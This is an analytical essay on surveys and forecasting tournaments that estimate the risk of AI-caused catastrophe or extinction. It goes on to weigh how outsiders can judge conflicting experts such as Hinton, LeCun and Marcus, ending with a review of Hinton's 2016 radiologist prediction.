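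Asking researchers for their top worry can leave out many of their other concerns. Respondents to the UCL survey also chose from a list of possible harms, and Tech Brew reports that 77% picked misinformation, though only 9% mentioned it in the open question. Similarly, 65% picked the use of personal data without consent, while 4% wrote about privacy. The ratio is about 9 to 1 for misinformation and 16 to 1 for privacy, so the 3.4% can't be used to estimate the share of researchers who take existential risk seriously.

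Researchers could sincerely believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still rank it below fake news, even though a 5% chance of eight billion deaths means an expected toll of 400 million. Most people don't decide what to worry about by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. Plenty of adults would put their own chance of eventually dying of heart disease above 5% and still say that money or their children worried them most. Grace's 5% also includes disempowerment, and the main version of her question had no deadline, so the danger may have felt remote.

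The sceptic still has a point, because if half of all researchers firmly believed there was at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, more than 3% would probably have mentioned it unprompted. The UCL result makes it a little more likely that many of Grace's respondents chose 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

The open question is a good way to find out what researchers have on their minds and what they would probably raise in a short meeting with a minister. The answers are strong evidence that most of them are not preoccupied with extinction. Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far in implying that they aren't concerned about it, because someone can be concerned about several things and name only one. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster also needs some idea of how likely it is, and even a rough probability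 is more useful for that than a list of worries.

According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of respondents to the UCL survey thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Tech Brew splits the 87% into 54% who saw more benefits and 33% who thought the two were about equal. Only 9% saw more risks. These views don't rule out concern about extinction, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still give extinction a 5% chance, as many of the optimists in Grace's survey did. The UCL respondents also thought it was more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

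### What a probability hides

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided probabilities. They argue that Grace's survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions reveal very little about how uncertain researchers are or how differently they think about risk.

This is a fair criticism of any single answer. Someone might answer 50% because they know how a coin behaves, or because they are guessing at a true-or-false question in a language they can't read. The two answers would look the same on Grace's form.

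It is less fair to the survey as a whole, because Grace's team published the full spread of answers, which shows plenty of disagreement. An open question also leaves out information, including everything a respondent would have put second.

The UCL team also concludes that researchers close to the technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed from it, an old idea in the sociology of technology. The survey doesn't really test this, because it recorded what people worried about but didn't measure how sure they were. A hundred people who were each certain of a different worry would have produced the same varied list.

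O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the low figure for existential risk that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Critics in Scientific American similarly say that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. But bias and privacy scored only 4.5% and 4.0% in the open question. If 3.4% makes existential risk a fringe concern, bias and privacy are nearly as marginal, which the critics presumably wouldn't accept. Even when few respondents name a risk, policymakers still need to know how likely it is.

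### Three other surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report that 24 senior researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The panel included Stuart Russell, who had signed the statement on extinction risk, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take Grace's survey. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students and two-thirds were from academia.

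O'Donovan and colleagues quote the survey's best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* makes the survey sound broader than it was. The sample was small, and more than half of it came from North America. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. The result is also weak evidence about extinction risk, because someone who thinks AGI needs a new method may still expect somebody to find one.

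The UCL paper cites a 2025 journal article by Bao and two colleagues, but their survey was conducted in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The 2,352 respondents were scientists at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Bao and colleagues grouped them by their pattern of answers about AI's social impacts. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In the dissertation, scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk, but scientists saw more benefit.

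In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States for the Pew Research Center. About 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of American adults. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public.

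The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics, so the group included people who don't build AI systems. Pew didn't weight the answers and says they represent only the experts who replied. People whose careers depend on AI also have a reason to expect that it will benefit them personally, regardless of how it affects others.

### What may have changed since

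The AAAI members' doubts about scaling look the most dated of all these results. Since then, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Some AAAI members would presumably answer differently now. Others could say they were right, because much of the progress in reasoning models has come from new training methods as well as from size. The question didn't specify what counts as a current approach, so the same events can support both answers.

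The list of worries has probably also shifted. In 2024, researchers who feared losing control of AI had few real incidents to cite, but they can now cite the break-ins of July 2026. More people would probably name alignment and control today, though it is less clear that many more would name extinction, given that Grace's respondents didn't become more worried in the year ChatGPT came out. The Pew experts may also be less confident about work now, since they answered before the companies thought they might soon automate their own researchers.

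The newer survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 is the nearest thing to an update. Most of its respondents favoured a slowdown or a stop. The closest UCL question asked whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew, about 40% disagreed and 29% agreed, but a researcher who was happy with the current pace could disagree without wanting a slowdown. Some respondents to the newer survey also answered while Jacob Coxon's resignation was in the news, unless the survey closed before September.

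## How experts, forecasters and safety specialists compare

Grace's survey took about 16 minutes to complete. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to spend months on similar questions and offered them money for accurate forecasts and for persuading each other. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

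The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of all people die within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. It did not count futures in which people survive without control over what happens to them, which Grace's question included.

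### The tournament's figures for AI

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians for AI alone.

| Group | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction through AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | Extinction through AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

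The AI experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but it comes from only 29 people. As a rough estimate, dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure, the AI experts seem to think about one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in six. Those ratios are fairly close, and the two groups disagree much more about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

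Experts and superforecasters also disagree about risks other than AI. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that experts gave extinction through nuclear war a 0.55% chance by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Participants with high estimates for AI tended to have high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. Such similar gaps in two unrelated subjects suggest that the groups differ in how they treat events that have never happened, though experts may also know their own subjects better.

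Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various threats. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in a closing survey, which asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet. Hadshar suggests they thought AI risk was underfunded, even if it deserved less money in total than nuclear war.

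Forecasts about distant events can't be checked for decades, so on those questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at this also do well on short-range questions. The participants who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group.

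This result is only weak support for the sceptics, because the top fifth of the AI experts was five people. Superforecasters also beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Under this method, a person who was right while nearly everyone else was wrong could easily score badly.

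### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome will come too late for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

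Some participants blame the format for how few people changed their minds. In comments under the announcement, one described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes from other members, and waits of a week or more for a reply, by which time the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Another wanted calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. The institute's later debates between 22 worried and sceptical participants were more focused, but they barely narrowed the gap.

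### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

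Although experts had a better record on AI than superforecasters, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts had also expected fast progress in green technology, but it didn't happen. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters thought $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. So the experts' better record on AI may partly reflect a general habit of expecting fast change.

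The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views on extinction to trust, but it found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI give some reason to raise their extinction estimate, and their own answers suggest by how much. In the closing survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or changes the world as much.

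| Group | Extinction by 2100, original forecast | By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The original forecasts here differ from those above because only some participants answered the closing survey. A typical superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming would go from about 0.2% to 1%, still far below Hinton's 10 to 20%. The real increase may be smaller, because the original question asked about extinction caused by AI and the later one didn't name a cause. But the gap between the groups shrinks from a factor of nine to a little over two when the deadline moves to 2200. Like the sceptics in the later debates, these superforecasters seem to think that much of the danger is further off.

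### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

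The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about an AI catastrophe, again defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Respondents answered separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the last from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

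| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Without any assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and over twelve times as likely by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into acting before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

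A reader with a view on the speed of progress can combine the two conditional forecasts. If rapid progress has a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%, close to the 5% that the median expert gave without any assumption about speed. If rapid progress has a 70% chance instead, the result is 7.6%.

This isn't strictly valid, because the 10% and the 2% are medians and may come from different people's answers.

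| Expert | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Chance of rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 5% | 2% | 30% | 2.9% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 60% | 28% |

The medians of the three middle columns are 10%, 2% and 30%, which again combine to 4.4%. But the median of the overall estimates is 2.9%, and their mean is about 10.9%. Combining averages this way would work for means if everybody gave rapid progress the same chance. It also leaves out futures between slow and rapid progress, so the 4.4% is best read as an illustration.

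The 30% is also an illustration. The average expert in the panel's first wave said 23% for rapid progress, but that figure shouldn't replace the 30%, because the question was what percentage of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. Someone who was certain that 23% would pick it would answer 23%, while giving rapid progress no chance of winning the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the number as a probability and changed the wording after critics spotted the problem.

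### Same event, different experts

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, after much faster progress than almost anyone expected, the panel's experts put it at 5%. The questions weren't identical, but the most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people. According to comments under the tournament's announcement, about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. The panel draws on a much wider group, and fewer than half of its experts are computer scientists or work in the AI industry.

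Profession seems to make little difference to how fast the panel's members expect AI to advance. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found clear differences in only 7.8% of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. These questions were about progress, so the groups may still differ over risk.

The institute has also started asking AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast from four of the strongest models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100, more than twice the experts' figures. These answers deserve some interest because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test that July. But they may not be independent evidence, since the models learned from text in which people argue about this question.

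The groups rank differently on smaller disasters. Ninth-wave respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters expect serious accidents from AI, though in 2022 they doubted that the accidents would grow into something that kills a tenth of humanity.

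The threshold also explains part of the contrast with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that 18 of these each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things continued as usual, whereas the panel's figure for 2030 is 0.3%. But the study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. A million deaths is far less than a tenth of humanity, and a very bad cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

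Even so, the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. The panel's experts put the chance of an event causing $100 billion in damage or 50 deaths by 2050 at 62%, and thought that if one happened, there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. Together, those figures imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 for all kinds of AI accident combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one occurring would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower, but probably not as low as 16%. People who rate two dozen dangers one at a time may well overestimate each of them.

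### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This time AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all office-type work, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050 and superforecasters expect it in 2047.

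The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on something they consider 80% likely, so their overall chance by that year is 40%. The median expert gives a 75% conditional chance by 2065, so the overall chance probably reaches 50% around 2057. These dates also show that most of the panel considers rapid progress by 2030 unlikely, which is why the estimate that assumes no particular pace of progress is closer to the slow-progress estimate than to the rapid-progress one.

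Superforecasters no longer predict later AI timelines than experts do. Between the first and eighth waves, they raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

### Mathematics came early

One advance in AI has already come much earlier than the panel expected. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

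Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. Some low answers for 2027 and 2030 also had little to do with mathematics, since several forecasters pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. That wait can't explain the 60% for 2040, though, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less even for that year.

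The panel also underestimated AI progress in other areas. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a panel member. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which he thought was bullish. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also quotes the 2024 round of Grace's survey, some of which is evidently now public. Its median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like these in about 2054.

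Company leaders best predicted the speed of AI progress. Todd thinks that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. But most forecasters were right to expect little change so far in jobs and economic growth. Both kinds of prediction matter because extinction risk depends on AI's effects on the world as well as its abilities. If AI's results in mathematics are a sign of rapid progress, that is a reason to move from the panel's 2% estimate for slow progress towards its 10% estimate for rapid progress. Mathematics alone doesn't justify adopting the 10% estimate, because the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical work.

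The same experts expect rapid progress to do a lot of good. In the tenth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it's slow. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe could therefore still want it, although many of the people at risk might want a say in the decision.

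### What safety leaders think

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people who answered in February let the organisers publish their responses. The median was 25% and the mean 34%.

| Group | Asked in | Event by about 2100 | Median |
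|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 5% |
| Published AI researchers (Grace) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |

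Grace's survey is the best comparison for the safety leaders because both questions include disempowerment. The least worried of the 59 safety leaders gave 5%, the same as Grace's median respondent. However, part of their 25% estimate covers outcomes other than death. One safety leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

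The safety leaders also expect AGI much sooner. Their median date for a 50% chance is 2033, although their definition includes physical work, which makes it harder to meet in that respect than the panel's. Safety leaders who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timing explains only a little of the disagreement among them.

One critic objected that the organisers had largely invited people from a single intellectual circle and then sent them reading by its most prominent members, so their agreement was weak evidence of what the wider field thought. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted that the guests were drawn disproportionately from that circle, but said that attendees' votes soon decided which essays came first, and that many had probably answered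 before reading them.

The objection is right about the guest list, but that doesn't show that the 25% is too high. Another commenter listed several groups with distinct views, including Yudkowsky's circle, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. The median would probably have been higher with more guests from Yudkowsky's circle and lower with more academics.

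### Which comes first, the worry or the work

Safety researchers may be worried because of what they learned from studying the subject, or they may have chosen the subject because they were already worried. Self-selection alone can produce a very worried field, even if the work changes nobody's estimate of the risk. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 put the risk at 30% and 9,000 put it at 3%. If 10% of the worried researchers and 0.5% of the others go into safety work, the new field has 100 worried members and 45 unworried ones. Its median estimate is 30%, while the median for all 10,000 is 3%.

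Some people also leave safety research. A researcher who studies the risk for two years and decides it's small has little reason to stay, and will probably be working on something else by the next survey. The answers of those who remain would then seem to show that studying the risk makes people more worried about it.

Hinton and Bengio became concerned about extinction decades after they entered AI, so that concern can't have drawn them to the field. But we hear about them partly because they changed their minds, which LeCun never did. In the tournament, months of exposure to the arguments didn't make superforecasters noticeably more worried. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who looks into the subject will come to share the safety leaders' view, although a few months of comment threads provide much less exposure than a career.

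A proper test would require asking new researchers for their estimates before they chose a specialty and again several years later, and tracking those who quit. If people who started at 3% regularly rose to 20% after working on safety, it would be much more plausible that studying the risk raises estimates. If they stayed at 3% or left, safety researchers' high estimates would mostly reflect who had joined the field.

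Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by forecasting over short periods, when the world mostly stays the same. In the tournament's accuracy check, predicting no change did well partly because so many questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Someone who habitually predicts that dramatic events won't happen will do well on such questions and will also give extinction a very low probability, whether or not they know anything about AI.

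## How to judge a researcher's expertise and record

Someone choosing between Hinton and LeCun is much like a juror who hears two qualified witnesses contradict each other and can't redo the work of either. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether such a person can ever have good reasons to trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what third parties think of them (including degrees and prizes), their interests and biases, and their record of being right. Interests matter most for people who had shares or a salary to lose, while an outsider can apply the other four to anyone.

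Goldman also separates two meanings of "expert". In the strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about their subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly. In the weak sense, they know the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it, even if their own conclusion is wrong. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert on AI extinction in the strong sense, because nobody knows whether it will happen. Hinton, LeCun and Yudkowsky may all be experts in the weak sense. Field tested for roughly this kind of expertise by asking researchers about concepts from safety research.

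### Following an argument from outside

Most people can't check whether a training method would give a superintelligence the wrong goals, but they can see whether each side answers the other's points. If one expert rebuts every objection while the other keeps avoiding the same one, Goldman takes that as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, since witnesses can be coached to give them.

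Neither camp clearly does better on this test. Marcus wrote on 10 September 2026 that Yudkowsky and Soares's book made the best attempt he had seen to explain how a superintelligence would kill everyone, but that the attempt was still weak. The sceptics' case also has a gap, because LeCun's answer to the problem of controlling something smarter than humans is a design that the frontier companies aren't using. Neither calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous" nor reporting a gut feeling that the risk is 10 to 20% is an argument.

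Readers also tend to get these arguments second-hand. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* recommends an earlier post, *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), but credits Tao's warning to Matteo Wong, a journalist who had interviewed him. That mistake is harmless, but a summary can just as easily change "disempowerment" to "extinction".

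*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, questions whether laypeople reliably reach better-justified views by judging the experts instead of the issue. It accepts that Goldman had good reasons for trying this approach, since experts usually know far more about the issue than laypeople do. That advantage is smaller on AI extinction risk than in medicine, because no AI researcher has seen a superintelligence, whereas a doctor has seen thousands of patients. It therefore makes sense for an outsider to judge the researchers and also think about the parts of the argument that need no mathematics.

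### Which part of the claim a person knows about

The claim that AI will cause human extinction covers at least four subjects, and few people have worked on more than one or two of them.

| Part of the claim | Whose work bears on it | What they still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do | AI researchers, frontier company staff | How far progress will go in the long run |
| Whether people can control it | Safety researchers, computer security specialists | How systems far beyond today's would behave |
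| Whether it could kill everyone | Biologists, epidemiologists, weapons specialists | What a superintelligence might invent |
| How society would respond | Economists, historians, political scientists | How people would treat a threat with no precedent |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are as well qualified as anyone for the first row, and Christiano and Hubinger for the second. None of them is known for studying pathogens or how governments behave in an emergency.

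The table makes confidence in extinction harder to justify than confidence that it won't happen. Someone who expects everyone to die needs all four parts to go badly, or at least the last two not to save us, while a sceptic needs only one part to be very unlikely. LeCun mostly relies on the first two, arguing that language models won't become superintelligent and that engineers can build limits into any system that does. Both claims are within his field, though he could still be wrong about them.

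Marcus applied a similar distinction to Jacob Coxon. Coxon had worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Marcus thought this qualified him to report what people at the two companies commonly believe. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed Coxon up, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" There is little reason to doubt either of them about what their colleagues say at work.

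Those colleagues could be wrong. Marcus sees less reason to think that AI company staff have broad expertise about how the world works. He says the people who are worried know nothing about how war works, which matters if they are imagining a war between humans and machines. Talking Points Memo likewise complains that most worried insiders know very little about the fields involved in their extinction scenarios.

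Even Coxon's inside knowledge was mainly about attitudes. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised him for offering no emails, screenshots or specific decisions that a regulator could act on. A description of a particular ignored warning would have been much stronger evidence than a report that people are afraid, because others could have checked it.

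Marcus's distinction also applies to Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is outside his field when he says that humans would survive a war with machines. LeCun has recommended a similar rule. He told Axios that people should listen to economists about job losses, not to the heads of AI companies (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). By that standard, anyone who wants to know whether an engineered virus could kill everybody should ask a virologist before asking LeCun or Hinton.

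### What prizes and citations show

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because a degree or a prize means that established experts in a field approved of someone's work. The Turing Award is therefore strong evidence that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understand neural networks. It can't show who is right about extinction, because the three disagree and the judges were rewarding research rather than forecasts. Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics has the same limitation.

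A researcher can collect thousands of citations for a better way to label photographs without ever having thought about whether AI might escape control. In Grace's survey, highly cited respondents were almost exactly as likely as everyone else to give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, so counting only their answers would barely change that result.

Credentials work best where somebody has already proved their competence. If a surgeon's patients recover, Goldman argues, we can reasonably trust the people that surgeon trains and recommends. Nobody can vouch for others in this way on AI extinction, because no one has a record of predicting extinctions correctly. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise. A prize is still a good reason to listen to someone on the first row of the table, but a poor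 reason to accept their views on the other three.

### When agreement counts

If an expert is twice as likely to be worried when the danger is real as when it isn't, one worried expert should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that it's real from 10% to about 18%. Ten experts who became worried independently should raise it above 99%, because each one doubles the odds, so ten turn odds of 1:9 into 1,024:9. But if nine of the ten copied the first, the estimate should rise only to about 18%.

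Real experts are somewhere between fully independent thinkers and blind followers. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. A colleague who agrees 80% of the time either way adds nothing. One who agrees 90% of the time when the first is right, but only 60% when the first is wrong, multiplies the odds that the first is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. So a small group of independent thinkers can outweigh a much larger group of followers.

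Experts can form an independent judgment by running their own experiments, or by hearing a colleague's reasons and looking hard for flaws without finding any. Bengio took the second approach when he spent weeks asking people for reasons not to worry, as did METR when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20% is less useful as independent evidence because it already includes his colleagues' opinions.

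Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputes Coxon's independence. He accepts that Coxon has technical ability, but argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked at either company. The evidence includes a 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds the movement, though Goertzel learned of the scholarship second-hand and is openly hostile to the movement. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's fear of extinction is less an independent conclusion than a view he shared with friends, but his reports about his colleagues are just as credible.

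The same discount applies to the sceptics. Superforecasters know each other and discuss their forecasts, and many AI researchers who dismiss extinction risk have probably never examined it, but picked up the attitude from a supervisor.

The size of the discount isn't settled. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If hundreds of good researchers compared Hinton with LeCun and most picked Hinton, their choice would be some evidence in his favour, even if they then repeated everything he said.

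### Four predictions that have come due

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because questions that are hard to answer in advance can become easy to answer later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Hinton, Amodei, LeCun and Marcus have each made a well-known prediction that is now old enough to check.

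The most famous prediction is Hinton's. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but added that "it might be ten years", as Inside Story quotes him. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody pushed back.

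This was terrible career advice. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since then. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised jobs. Headcount alone would be a weak measure, because training places limit how many radiologists there can be, but rising pay and empty posts are hard to explain if machines have taken the work. The shortage of 600 imaging technologists around San Francisco, mentioned in the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), is not good evidence against Hinton, because technologists take the scans and he was talking about the doctors who read them.

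As a technical forecast, the remark has proved more accurate than its reputation suggests. In September 2026 researchers from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several hospitals published *RADAR*, an AI model that looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen on CT scans. In a test on 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, and the other three, all senior doctors, did only slightly better than the model, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. The result covers one type of scan, and in ordinary practice doctors also use a patient's symptoms and history, but it came just within Hinton's ten years. Not long before, Gans had written that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for.

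According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a generous reading of his own words, since he had also given advice about whom to train. Gans distinguishes more carefully between what AI would be able to do, which was within Hinton's expertise, and whether hospitals should stop training doctors, which depended on many things outside it.

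Reading scans turned out to take only about a third of a radiologist's time. Insurers were reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, where one fault could harm many patients at once, and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The radiologist John Mongan says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Hinton was wrong about how society would respond (the bottom row of the table), a subject on which his prizes were not evidence of expertise.

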